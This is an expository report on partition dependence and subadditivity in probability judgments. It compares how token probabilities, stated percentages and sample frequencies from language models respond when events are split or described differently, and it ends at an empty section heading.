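# Partition dependence in language model probabilities: token probabilities, stated numbers and sample frequencies compared

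## Partition dependence and the three ways to read a model's probability

Partition dependence is a change in an event's assigned probability that comes only from how a question divides the possible outcomes into options. This division is called a partition, and its options exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Psychologists first described the effect in people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce probabilities for events. A researcher can obtain these from the likelihood of the words in an answer, from a percentage that the model writes, or from how often an answer recurs when the researcher repeats the question. The three methods can give different numbers for the same event, and changing the partition may affect each number by a different amount.

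A well-known experiment on causes of death in the United States shows this kind of inconsistency. One group of people judged the probability of death from natural causes to be 58%. Another group judged the parts of that category separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. The three parts cover the same deaths as the whole category, so probability theory requires the two figures to be equal, but they differ by 15 percentage points.

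### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained results of this kind by changing what a probability is attached to. In standard probability theory it belongs to an event, so two descriptions of one event must receive the same number. In support theory it belongs to the description, which the theory calls a hypothesis. Each hypothesis A has some degree of support, s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

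P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

It follows that the probabilities of two complementary hypotheses sum to one, since P(A, B) and P(B, A) are shares of the same total. Showing that the probabilities in finer divisions sum to more than one requires a further assumption about how support depends on wording. This assumption rests on a distinction that Brenner and Koehler explain between explicit disjunctions, which list their components ("heart disease, cancer or other natural causes"), and implicit disjunctions, which do not ("natural causes"). Replacing the implicit form with the explicit one is called unpacking, and it raises support.

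Suppose, for illustration, that "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4, so that natural causes get a probability of 60%. If unpacking natural causes raises their support to 8, their probability rises to 8/12, or 67%. If the question instead unpacks only the alternative, into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes, the alternative's support might rise to 6, and the probability of natural causes would fall to 50%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that judged probability rises when the question unpacks the hypothesis under judgment and falls when it unpacks the alternative.

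The same assumption explains the 73%. A person who judges cancer alone weighs it against "any other cause", a packed description that gets less support than its contents would if listed separately. Cancer's share therefore comes out too large. The same happens with heart disease and the remaining natural causes, so the sum includes all three excesses.

Tversky and Koehler also found that this excess of the parts over the whole, called subadditivity, was greater when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. A frequency judgment is a person's estimate of how common an outcome is, whereas a language model's sample frequency, described below, is a count that the researcher makes. The closest equivalent to a frequency judgment for a model would be a prompt asking for a number of cases instead of a percentage.

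*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, tested support theory's assumption on experts by giving physicians brief clinical cases. The pattern described by its subtitle, "Discounting Unspecified Possibilities", is that physicians give too little weight to diagnoses that nobody has named.

### Subadditivity, unpacking and partition dependence

These three terms refer to different comparisons, though writers often use them interchangeably. An experiment can find one effect without the others.

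Subadditivity compares the probabilities of different events, a whole and its parts, while the unpacking effect compares judgments of a single event under two descriptions. A survey of probability scales, *Medicine in words and numbers*, measured both with the same material. Participants read a clinical vignette and gave probabilities to diagnosis A, diagnosis B and a residual option, O, for everything else. Some saw this short list, and others saw a long one that unpacked O. The researchers counted a total above 100% for A, B and O as subadditivity, and a higher probability for the compound O in the long list than for the plain O in the short list as an unpacking effect. Subadditivity appeared in all three vignettes and with all three response scales. It appeared even in the short list, where O was still packed, but was significantly stronger in the long one.

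Subadditivity can arise even in someone whose answers do not depend on how events are described. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, note that a person who answered 0.5 to every question would violate the rules of probability in much the way that people do. A weaker pull toward 50% is enough to produce subadditivity. Suppose that every answer lies one sixth of the way from a coherent underlying estimate to 50%. An event with an underlying estimate of 60% then gets an answer of 58%, while its three parts, at 20% each, get 25% each and sum to 75%. An event and its complement still sum to 100%. These results are close to the figures for natural causes, yet they do not depend on what a description brings to mind. Giving the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts is therefore weak evidence that wording matters. An unpacking effect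 is better evidence, because the event stays the same and only its description changes.

Partition dependence in the strict sense also keeps the event the same, but changes the set of options around it. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced it with a small change of wording. People asked for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" tend to think of two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it is not. People asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday tend to think of seven. Fox and Rottenstreich call the first a case partition and the second a class partition. With no other information, an even division gives Sunday 1/2 in the first and 1/7 in the second. This equal share, 1/n for n options, is called the ignorance prior. Participants' judgments leaned toward whichever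 ignorance prior the wording suggested.

The judgment here depends on how many options the person treats as comparable. Forgotten possibilities are not a plausible explanation, since everyone knows that a week has seven days. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found the same bias in a setting closer to professional practice, where an analyst lists events and an assessor gives a probability to each. They suggest that the assessor starts from equal probabilities for all the listed events and then adjusts them too little. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* expresses a similar idea as a weighted sum of the support for the event and a term for the prior belief, which can be used to calculate how large a partition effect should be.

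The original experiments were small. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), a preregistered replication, reports their figures. In the first study of 2003, 53 people answered questions about three events with the class wording and 41 answered with the case wording. With the class wording, 49% of answers were exactly or nearly 1/n, compared with 19% with the case wording. In another study, participants read part of a recommendation letter for one of 100 applicants to a company that would make 10 offers. The median judgment that she would get an offer was 40% with the case wording and 23% with the class wording, so information about the applicant did not remove the effect.

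One of the 2003 studies addressed the objection that class wordings might make any event sound less likely. Participants judged how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. The case partition again suggests 1/2, but five of the seven days are weekdays, so the class partition suggests 5/7. This time judgments were higher with the class wording, averaging 72% against 61% with the case wording.

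Ding and Feldman repeated these studies with 603 American participants recruited online, about half for each wording. They updated some items and told participants how many teams were in the sports league. The table gives the ignorance priors and the median judgments.

| Event judged | Case prior | Median, case wording | Class prior | Median, class wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 23.75% | 14% | 15% |
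| A given team of seven wins the scoring title | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| A given stock of thirty rises most | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| The applicant gets an offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction, but the difference for the stock was not significant, and the difference for the team was significant in only one of two tests. Ding and Feldman concluded that the replication was mostly successful, with weaker effects than in 2003. The individual answers suggest that people moved toward the ignorance prior more than they simply adopted it. Of the people who read the case wording about Sunday, only 19% answered within five percentage points of 50%, while a third answered within five points of 1/7. That third had presumably counted the days, although the question did not prompt them to.

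The replication also checked complementary events by asking each participant to judge both the probability that the event would happen and the probability that it would not. In nine of the ten combinations of item and wording, it found no sign that the two judgments failed to sum to 100%. Participants saw the two questions together, which made consistency easy. Still, the result shows that someone can be coherent within one partition and give a different answer under another, so checking that "yes" and "no" sum to 100% will not detect partition dependence.

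### Token probability, stated probability and sample frequency

With people, researchers normally have only the number a person gives. With a language model, they can also measure probability in other ways, and this report calls each procedure for getting a probability from a model a readout. The question about Sunday works with all three readouts. The prompts below are illustrations.

| Readout | Prompt | Quantity recorded |
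|---|---|---|
| Token probability | "Will Sunday be the hottest day in Chicago next week? Answer yes or no." | The probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next word, as a share of the total for "yes" and "no" |
| Stated probability | "What is the probability that Sunday will be the hottest day in Chicago next week? Reply with a percentage only." | The percentage in the reply |
| Sample frequency | "Will Sunday be the hottest day in Chicago next week? Think it over, then answer yes or no." Sent 100 times, each time in a new conversation | The share of the 100 replies that end in "yes" |

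A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into token probabilities, which sum to one. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability. This is convenient when an answer has several tokens, because their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. If the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, has a probability of 0.4, the answer has a probability of 0.20. The log-probabilities are −0.69 and −0.92, which sum to −1.61, the logarithm of 0.20.

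To write a reply, the program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can lead to different replies. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draws follow the model's own probabilities. The program divides the scores by the temperature before it converts them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Near 0, the most probable token is drawn practically every time, and above 1, the differences between the tokens' probabilities shrink. If "no" has a probability of 80% and "yes" 20% at a temperature of 1, then "yes" falls to about 6% at 0.5 and rises to about 33% at 2.

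Sample frequency therefore depends on the temperature, which the researcher chooses. At a temperature of 1, when the model immediately gives a one-word answer, sample frequency estimates token probability with some sampling error. If "yes" has a probability of 20%, its frequency in 100 replies will typically be off by about four percentage points. The two measure different things when the model writes out some reasoning first, as in the third prompt, because the reasoning varies between replies. Sample frequency averages over this variation, whereas a token probability read at the end of one reply depends only on that reply's reasoning.

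A stated probability is also made of tokens, but the researcher reads the number the model wrote and ignores how likely the model was to write it. If a model writes "14%", the researcher records 14% whether the token for "14" had a probability of 0.9 or 0.2. Zhu and Griffiths used this readout with four models from 2023: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They gave every model the standing instruction to "respond only with a number corresponding to a probability between 0 and 1". They also sent each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. The five answers and their mean are all stated probabilities, not sample frequencies in the sense used here.

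### Separate and joint questioning

A researcher who wants probabilities for all seven days can send a separate prompt for each day (separate questioning) or one prompt that lists all seven as options (joint questioning). The choice determines which of the effects described above can appear.

When a model is questioned about each event separately, its answer about Monday is not in the context when it answers about Sunday, so the seven probabilities can sum to 150% as easily as to 100%. This holds for all three readouts. Zhu and Griffiths questioned four models in this way about 24 pairs of events, half on the weather and half on politics. One of their tests amounts to a test for subadditivity. The event "A or B" divides into two exclusive parts, "A" and "B but not A", so subtracting the stated probability of the whole from the sum of the parts should give zero, but people's answers usually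 give a positive number. Across this and the other tests, all four models deviated from zero in the pattern that Zhu and Griffiths describe for people. This is direct evidence of subadditivity in language models' stated probabilities under separate questioning, although these models are now several generations old.

Joint questioning limits the total in two of the three readouts. If the prompt labels the days A to G, the token probabilities of the seven letters cannot sum to more than one, because they are shares of a single distribution. Sample frequencies cannot either, provided that each reply names one day. A total that looks coherent in these two readouts is therefore a product of the method, not evidence that the model is coherent. Stated numbers have no such limit. A model that writes seven percentages in one reply can use the earlier figures to make the total 100%, but it may fail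 to, as the participants in *Medicine in words and numbers* did with three diagnoses on one list.

Partition dependence can appear under both joint and separate questioning. In joint questioning, the partition is the printed list of options, which the researcher can change by listing six days individually or merging them into "another day". In separate questioning there is no list, but the wording can still imply a partition, as the two questions about Sunday did for people. A researcher who asks separate questions to avoid partition effects may therefore still get them.

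### Changes in the estimate and changes in the instrument

Suppose Sunday gets 40% when the only alternative is "another day" and 20% when the prompt lists all seven days. The model may in some sense estimate Sunday's chances differently in the two cases, or its estimate may be the same and only the readout may have changed. The probability of the letter A can partly reflect a general preference for the first option on a list, and the longer list divides the probability among seven letters instead of two. A stated percentage can reflect a preference for round numbers. A count of final answers may not show the estimate at all. If a model puts Sunday at 20% and always gives the likelier answer, it will write "no" in all 100 conversations.

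In their last study, Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether people are pulled toward the ignorance prior even when they make a choice instead of giving a number. Participants could take 10 dollars for certain or bet on winning 50 dollars if a particular stock rose more than any of the other 29 in the Dow Jones index. The share who took the bet was 23% with the case wording and 11% with the class wording, which suggested that the partition affected more than how people fill in a scale. Ding and Feldman did not replicate this difference, as 21% took the bet with the case wording and 24% with the class wording. However, they had dropped the real payments, and the numerical question about the same stock had not produced a significant difference either, so their result is little evidence that the effect occurs only with numerical answers.

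A language model allows a more direct test, because a researcher can take all three readouts from the same model, for the same event and under the same two partitions. If only the token probability moved, the first explanation to check would be the letters or their order. If all three moved by similar amounts, a change in some common estimate would be more likely. All three would still depend on the wording of the prompt, though, and whether any of them amounts to a belief is a further question. No published experiment appears to have made this full comparison with packed and unpacked descriptions of the same events. Most of the evidence comes from studies that used one readout, or that compared readouts without changing the partition.

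## What splitting an event does to each readout

When a question splits an event into parts, the size and direction of the change in the event's reported probability depend on how the readout turns the model's underlying estimate into a number. In an invented example, event A has an underlying probability of 0.4 and event B has 0.6. A second version of the question splits B into B1 and B2, with 0.3 each. A consistent readout would give B a total of 0.6 in both versions.

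### Joint questioning

A simple rule can describe how token probabilities or sample frequencies for a list of options distort the underlying probabilities. It raises each option's probability p to a power *a* and divides by the total for all listed options:

r(X) = p(X)^*a* / Σ p(Y)^*a*

A power below 1 flattens the distribution toward equal shares, and a power above 1 exaggerates the differences. With *a* = 0.5, the rule takes square roots. As a single option, B gets 0.77 / (0.63 + 0.77) = 0.55. After the split, the square roots for B1 and B2 are 0.55 each, so B gets a total of 1.10 / (0.63 + 1.10) = 0.63. The table gives the results for four values of *a*.

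| Power *a* | B as one option | B as two options, added together | Log-odds shift for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.63 | +0.35 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.46 | −1.39 |

The last column is the change in ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A short calculation gives it for any number of parts. As one option, B has odds against A of (p(B)/p(A))^*a*. If the question splits B into n equal parts, each part contributes (p(B)/n)^*a*, and the n contributions add up to n^(1−*a*) × p(B)^*a*. The split therefore multiplies B's odds by n^(1−*a*), which gives

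log-odds shift = (1 − *a*) ln n

Splitting an event raises its reported probability whenever *a* is below 1, where the readout flattens the distribution, and lowers it whenever *a* is above 1, where the readout sharpens it. Splitting B into ten parts instead of two would raise its reported probability to 0.79 at *a* = 0.5 and lower it to 0.03 at *a* = 3.

B's probability does not appear in the formula, which makes log-odds a better scale than percentage points for comparing readouts. The shift of 0.35 that takes B from 55% to 63% would take an event at 88% only to 91%. The formula assumes that the parts are equally probable. If B1 has 90% of B's probability and B2 has 10%, the shift at *a* = 0.5 is 0.23 instead of 0.35, because a small part adds little to the total.

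At *a* = 3, splitting B also changes which event looks more likely. B has a reported probability of 0.77 to A's 0.23 when it is a single option, but a total of 0.46 to A's 0.54 when it is split in two. As *a* increases further, the readout selects the most likely option almost every time. That option is B before the split and A after it, so splitting B lowers its reported probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0, even though the underlying estimate stays at 0.6.

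### The power rule and the ignorance prior

Economists and psychologists have arrived at this rule, or one very close to it, from different starting points. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, derives it from a compromise. A person wants to report something close to their real estimate p, but also wants to remain noncommittal, which means staying close to the uniform distribution u over the listed options. The person therefore chooses the report r that minimises

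*a* × D(r, p) + (1 − *a*) × D(r, u)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Written out, the expression reduces to Σ r ln r − *a* Σ r ln p plus a constant, and it is smallest when r is proportional to p^*a*. The rule is also a special case of support theory, in which the support for an event equals its probability raised to the power *a*.

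Suleymanov tested the rule on data from an earlier coin-flipping experiment. One fixed power fitted people's answers better overall than undistorted probabilities did, but the undistorted probabilities fitted better for some partitions. He concluded that the power probably varies with the partition, because a person may be confident that a stock index will end the year below 7,000 but much less confident about whether it will end between 6,500 and 7,000. If splitting B changes the power from *a* to *a*′, the shift becomes (1 − *a*′) ln n + (*a*′ − *a*) ln(p(B)/p(A)). The shift then depends on B's probability, so a power estimated from one partition may not predict the effect of another.

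Fox and Rottenstreich had already built the ignorance prior into support theory. Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition–Edit–Count*, give their model in terms of odds. With w for the weight on evidence, between 0 and 1, its logarithm is

ln(odds of B) = (1 − w) ln(n_B / n_A) + w ln(s_B / s_A)

Here n_B and n_A are the numbers of options the person counts for B and its alternative, and s_B and s_A are the support that the evidence gives each side. In the example, splitting B changes the ratio of options from 1/1 to 2/1 but leaves the evidence ratio at 0.6/0.4. Splitting B into n parts therefore changes the log-odds by (1 − w) ln n, the formula above with w in place of *a*. The two models differ when the parts are unequal. The ignorance-prior model counts options regardless of size, so it still gives a shift of 0.35 for the 90/10 split, compared with 0.23 under the power rule.

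In one of Fox and Levav's experiments, the weight on evidence was close to zero. The experimenter dealt two of five playing cards to each of 104 participants and kept three, and a participant who ended up with the ace won a dollar. He then looked at his three cards and turned none, one or two of the non-ace cards face up. The probability that he held the ace was always 3/5, because he could always find two other cards to turn up. The median answers were 3/5, 1/2 and 1/3, which match his share of the cards still face down in each case.

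In a later study, participants had some relevant knowledge, and the effect was weaker. They estimated the chance that the Dodgers, a baseball team with a stronger record than its opponent, would win both games of a weekend. One group assumed that the team would win at least one game, and the other that it would not lose both. The two assumptions are equivalent, but the second makes it easier to think of three outcomes, only one of which is a double win. With the first wording, 70% of answers fell between 0.50 and 0.75, compared with 44% with the second. Most answers in both groups were not simple fractions such as 1/2 or 1/3, so participants were apparently adjusting for what they knew about the team.

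Ding and Feldman did not fit the model, but the medians in their replication allow a rough estimate of w. For the Sunday item, the ratio of options is 1/1 in the case wording and 1/6 in the class wording, so answers based on the ignorance prior alone would shift by ln(1/6), or −1.79. The observed medians shifted by −0.57, about 32% of that, so w, the weight on the evidence, is about 0.68. The table applies the same calculation to the other items.

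| Event judged | Observed log-odds shift | Shift from the ignorance prior alone | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | −0.57 | −1.79 | 0.68 |
| A given team of seven wins the scoring title | −0.35 | −1.79 | 0.81 |
| A given stock of thirty rises most | −0.75 | −3.37 | 0.78 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | +0.49 | +0.92 | 0.47 |
| The applicant gets an offer | −0.85 | −2.20 | 0.61 |

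All five values are below 1. In the original 2003 study, the medians of 40% and 23% for the job applicant give 0.63, almost the same as in the replication, even though the replication's participants were far more optimistic about her. These group estimates are probably too high because many people counted all seven days whichever wording they read. This reduces the difference between the groups and makes the pull toward the ignorance prior look weaker than it was. The value for the stock is also uncertain because the difference behind it was not significant. Not every human result falls below 1. Suleymanov cites two studies that found superadditivity, in which the parts sum to less than the whole.

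*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a theory of human judgment that can also produce a pull toward equal shares. In this theory, people estimate a probability by combining a small number of mental samples with a prior that treats all the options alike. Suppose a person draws ten samples and the prior adds one imaginary sample for each option. If six of the ten samples favour B, its estimated probability is 7/12, or 0.58, when B is one of two options, and 8/13, or 0.62, when B is split to make three, a log-odds shift of 0.13. If only one sample favours B, the estimate rises from 2/12 to 3/13, a shift of 0.41. Splitting therefore has a larger effect on improbable events, and a smaller effect when the person draws more samples. Under the power rule the shift is the same at every probability, so an experiment that splits both likely and unlikely events could distinguish the two explanations.

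### What temperature does

In language models, the power can come from the sampling temperature. When each option is a single token, such as a letter, dividing the scores by the temperature has the same effect as raising each token probability to the power 1/temperature and renormalising. The rows for *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 3 in the first table therefore correspond to sampling at temperatures of 2 and one third, respectively. A researcher could make the partition effect in sample frequencies positive, zero or negative by changing only the temperature.

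This calculation assumes that the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1 are consistent, with 0.6 for B in one prompt and 0.3 for each part of B in the other. Nothing in the design of a language model guarantees this, because the model computes new scores for each prompt. Any inconsistency at a temperature of 1 comes from the model's response to the different text, and only the further change at other temperatures comes from the temperature setting.

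Temperature has no comparable effect on a stated probability, since it changes how often the model writes each number, not the numbers themselves. Suppose that a model asked about B writes "60%" with probability 0.5, "55%" with probability 0.3 and "70%" with probability 0.2. The average of its answers is 60.5%. At a temperature of 2, the three answers become closer to equally common, but the average rises only to 61.0%. A researcher can still use the shift formula to summarise how stated numbers change after a split, but the resulting *a* only describes the answers and is not a setting of the program.

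### Whether listed options leave each other's odds alone

The power rule also predicts that adding an option leaves the odds between the existing options unchanged, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of A against B1, for example, are (0.4/0.3)^*a*, which doesn't depend on any other option. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this on Jev, an online classification service that returns a probability for each listed option. They gave it short texts, such as questions from bank customers, with the correct label and the strongest wrong label as options. They then added a third option and measured how far the log-odds between the original two moved.

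Every type of added option moved them. The root mean square shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 on the two main sets of texts, while repeating the same request produced random variation of about 0.16. The shift grew with the length of the list, reaching 1.02 with 255 options, most of them from unrelated subjects. A constant power would give a shift of zero in all these cases.

Rajput and colleagues also tested an ordinary token-probability readout, using a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with all the options listed in the prompt. Adding one option typically moved the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, two to three times the shift of 0.35 that the formula gives for splitting an option in two at *a* = 0.5. A change in the list could therefore easily hide the effect of the split in any single question. But much of the movement seems to cancel out over many questions. The average shift toward the correct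 label was only 0.18 when the added option resembled the wrong answer, and 0.02 when it paraphrased that answer. So the formula might describe an average over many events even where it fails for individual ones. The model was barely better than chance on these difficult texts, at 55% correct with two options, and a stronger model could be more stable.

The paraphrase test shows that repeated wording can be mistaken for a partition effect. A paraphrase of B covers all of B, whereas B1 covers only half. If a readout scores each option separately and gives both wordings the same score, B's odds double and its log-odds rise by 0.69. A split into two produces the same shift at *a* = 0, so a researcher who mistook the paraphrases for parts would conclude that the readout followed the ignorance prior completely. With a model that does score options separately, Rajput and colleagues measured a rise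 of 0.56 for the two wordings together. The rise was 0.43 for the Qwen readout and 0.11 for Jev. The options in a partition experiment must therefore be mutually exclusive parts, or the result will include this extra share for repeated wording.

### Separate questioning

Answers to separate questions need not sum to one. Suppose a model gives A 0.45, B 0.60, and each of B's two parts 0.38. The two parts sum to 0.76, which is 0.16 more than B gets as a whole. The total is therefore 1.05 for the coarse partition (A and B) and 1.21 for the fine one (A and the two parts of B).

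The pull toward 50% described earlier is one possible cause of such totals. The power rule produces this pull when *a* is below 1, because each prompt offers only "yes" and "no". At *a* = 0.5, B gets 0.55 as a whole, while its parts get 0.40 each and sum to 0.79. At *a* = 3, each part gets 0.07 and they sum to 0.15, compared with 0.77 for the whole. Sample frequencies from yes-or-no questions at a low temperature can therefore show strong superadditivity even if the model's probabilities at temperature 1 are consistent.

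Separate questions have the advantage that splitting B cannot change the answer for A, since the prompt about A stays the same. Rajput and colleagues found a similar independence when they asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option. Adding other options moved the ratio between two "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 on the log scale. However, the option with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the top choice from a joint list. They did not split events into parts, so the result does not show whether the probabilities of the parts would have summed to that of the whole.

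Many researchers divide each separate answer by the total so that the answers sum to one. This hides how far the original total exceeded one and can distort comparisons between readouts. The table shows the answers from the example before and after this step.

| Treatment of the separate answers | B as a whole | B as two parts, added together | Log-odds shift for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.76 | +0.75 |
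| Divided by the total | 0.57 | 0.63 | +0.24 |

If a study compares token probabilities for a list of letters, which always sum to one, with percentages that the model states in separate prompts, it changes both the readout and the form of questioning. Its results can't show which one caused a difference. Shifts of 0.24 for the token probabilities and 0.75 for the stated percentages would therefore not show that stated probabilities depend more on the partition. In the table, both figures come from the same answers.

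Normalising also makes A's probability differ between the partitions. The model gave A 0.45 both times, but after division by the total, A gets 0.43 in the coarse partition and 0.37 in the fine one. A fair comparison therefore needs the same question format for every readout, with all of the results normalised or none. Separate questions make this possible, because they let the researcher take all three readouts for each of A, B, B1 and B2. The researcher should also report the unnormalised totals. If B had three parts at 0.38 each, they would sum to 1.14, which has no log-odds, and only the total would show the size of the inconsistency.

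### When sample frequency equals token probability

When the model answers immediately with a single token and the program samples from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, sample frequency is only an estimate of token probability, not a separate source of evidence. This holds for both versions of a question, so the two readouts must show the same partition effect, apart from sampling error.

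Sampling error can be large compared with the effect. If the probability of B rises from 0.55 to 0.63, the difference between the two sample frequencies has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 100 replies per version, which is almost as large as the rise, and about 2 points with 1,000. Under these conditions, the token probabilities give the same information with one request per version. If the two readouts differ by more than sampling error can explain, that points to a difference in procedure, not to two different beliefs.

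Reasoning before the answer is one such difference. If a model's reasoning leads to a probability of 0.9 for B in half of its replies and 0.3 in the other half, the frequency of B will be close to 0.6, while a token probability read at the end of any one reply will be 0.9 or 0.3. A token probability read without any reasoning may match none of these figures. The model can also choose an answer while reasoning. If it writes down 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B and then names the most likely option, it will answer B every time. If B is split into two options and the model gives each 0.3, it will answer A every time, so the split takes B's frequency from 100% to zero even at a temperature of 1. Samples that concentrate too heavily on one answer would produce the same kind of reversal.

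Answers of several tokens complicate both readouts. At a temperature of 1, the frequency of a complete answer approaches the product of its token probabilities, but a researcher who reads only the first token measures something else, and different wordings of one answer divide its probability among them. At other temperatures, the result also depends on how the options are written. For example, A could be "blue" and the two parts of B "red square" and "red circle", with each word as one token. The program first chooses between "blue" and "red", which have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 before the temperature is applied. A temperature of one third then gives B 0.77, the same as if the question had not split it. If the answers were single letters, one for each option, the two parts of B would together get 0.46 at the same temperature.

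Even moderate temperatures make the two readouts differ. If the researcher computes token probabilities at a temperature of 1 but collects samples at 0.7, the token probabilities in the example give B 0.60 in both versions of the question, while B's sample frequency falls from 0.64 to 0.57 when the question splits B. The researcher can avoid this mismatch by recalculating the token probabilities at the sampling temperature.

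Truncated sampling has a similar effect but does not follow the power rule. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before each draw, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable ones or just enough to reach a chosen total probability. Splitting an event makes each of its parts less probable and so more likely to be discarded. If the question divides B into ten parts of 0.06 each, keeping only the five most probable tokens leaves A and four of the ten parts. B's frequency falls from 0.60 to 0.38, although the token probabilities of its parts before truncation still sum to 0.60.

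## The view that token probabilities are the model's credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. The case for reading a language model's credence from its token probabilities is that they come from the model's computation and directly determine what it is likely to say. The accuracy of a stated percentage depends on how well the model can report its own uncertainty, but token probabilities can be read without such a report. They also have a much finer resolution. A model that writes "1%" for two rare events might give "yes" a probability of 0.004 for one and 0.012 for the other, and one request per event is enough to measure this.

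The main difficulty with this view is that a token probability measures how likely a word such as "yes" is to come next in a text, which is not obviously the same as how strongly the model believes something.

### Credence as the probability of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition that connects the two, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They begin with the probability that the model answers "yes" to the question "Is it the case that p?" This figure is too low, because the model can also agree with "yeah" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all such answers to get as(p), and do the same for "no", "never" and other ways of disagreeing to get ds(p). Some probability also goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI cannot discuss the subject. The definition leaves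 these out by taking assent as a share of assent and dissent together:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose that "yes" has a probability of 0.40, other forms of assent 0.08, "no" 0.28, other forms of dissent 0.04, and evasive replies 0.20. The credence is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. Using only "yes" and "no" gives 0.40/0.68, or 0.59. Hofweber and colleagues regard this shortcut as an approximation whose accuracy researchers would have to check for each model.

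They also attach conditions to the proposal. A model that has only learned to predict text may have no beliefs, because the standard for its internal states is how well they predict the training data, whereas a belief is supposed to be true. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states, although human raters can reward only what they believe is true. The definition also covers only revealed belief, meaning belief that shows in a model's answers, so it fails for a model that lies by assenting to things it does not believe.

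The definition does not require credences to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that they ought to be, at least in a model trained to be truthful, using an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both p and "not p". The squared distances from the truth add up to 0.52, whereas credences of 0.5 in both would give 0.50. These totals are the same whether p is true or false, so the incoherent pair is less accurate either way. On this view, incoherent token probabilities are a failure of the model's rationality, not a problem for the definition.

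Partition dependence is harder to accommodate. The definition assigns a credence to a proposition, but a researcher has to express that proposition in a sentence to ask the model about it. "Did she die of natural causes?" and "Did she die of heart disease, cancer or another natural cause?" express the same proposition. If the second gets a higher probability of "yes", the formula gives that proposition two credences. In this respect, the formula resembles the one in support theory, which has the same form and assigns probabilities to descriptions.

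A defender can reply that the model believes the proposition more strongly under one description than under the other, and is irrational to that extent. This reply is consistent, but it could be given whatever the result, so the defender needs some independent sign that the number measures belief. Hofweber and colleagues suggest one when they write that a stronger belief is harder to give up in light of new evidence. If unpacking the question raised the probability of "yes" but did not make the model more resistant to contrary evidence, the wording would seem to have changed the model's answer without changing how strongly it believes the proposition.

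### Four ways to score an answer

Researchers use token probabilities in several calculations, and the description of an event enters each at a different point. When the model answers yes or no, the scored words are always the same, so the description can affect the result only through the question. When the model answers with an option letter, the scored words are also constant, but the prompt describes every option, and Rajput and colleagues found that adding an option can change the odds between the others.

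To measure whole-string likelihood, the researcher asks an open question such as "What did she die of?" and multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a given answer, which gives the probability of that exact wording. Suppose the two tokens of "natural causes" have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, so their product is 0.27. The unpacked answer "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" has eight tokens, counting the comma. If their probabilities are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95, the product is 0.0018. The unpacked answer gets a far lower score although it covers the same deaths, which is the opposite of the unpacking effect in people.

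Two answers can also be mutually exclusive when the events they describe are not. A death from cancer is a death from natural causes, but a model that answers "cancer" has not answered "natural causes". If the model gives "cancer" a probability of 25%, "heart disease" 20% and "natural causes" 10%, the two specific causes total 45%, while the category that includes them gets only 10%. This looks like extreme subadditivity, but a preference for specific answers would be enough to produce it.

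Length-normalised likelihood corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the nth root of their product for n tokens. In the example, this gives 0.52 for the short answer and 0.46 for the long one, so most of the penalty disappears. However, the scores are no longer probabilities, because the scores of different answers can add up to more than 1. A different answer with token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 would score 0.57, which together with the short answer's 0.52 makes 1.09. Predictable words also raise the score. A third token with a probability of 0.99 would take "natural causes" from 0.52 to 0.64 without adding any information.

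### Competition between wordings

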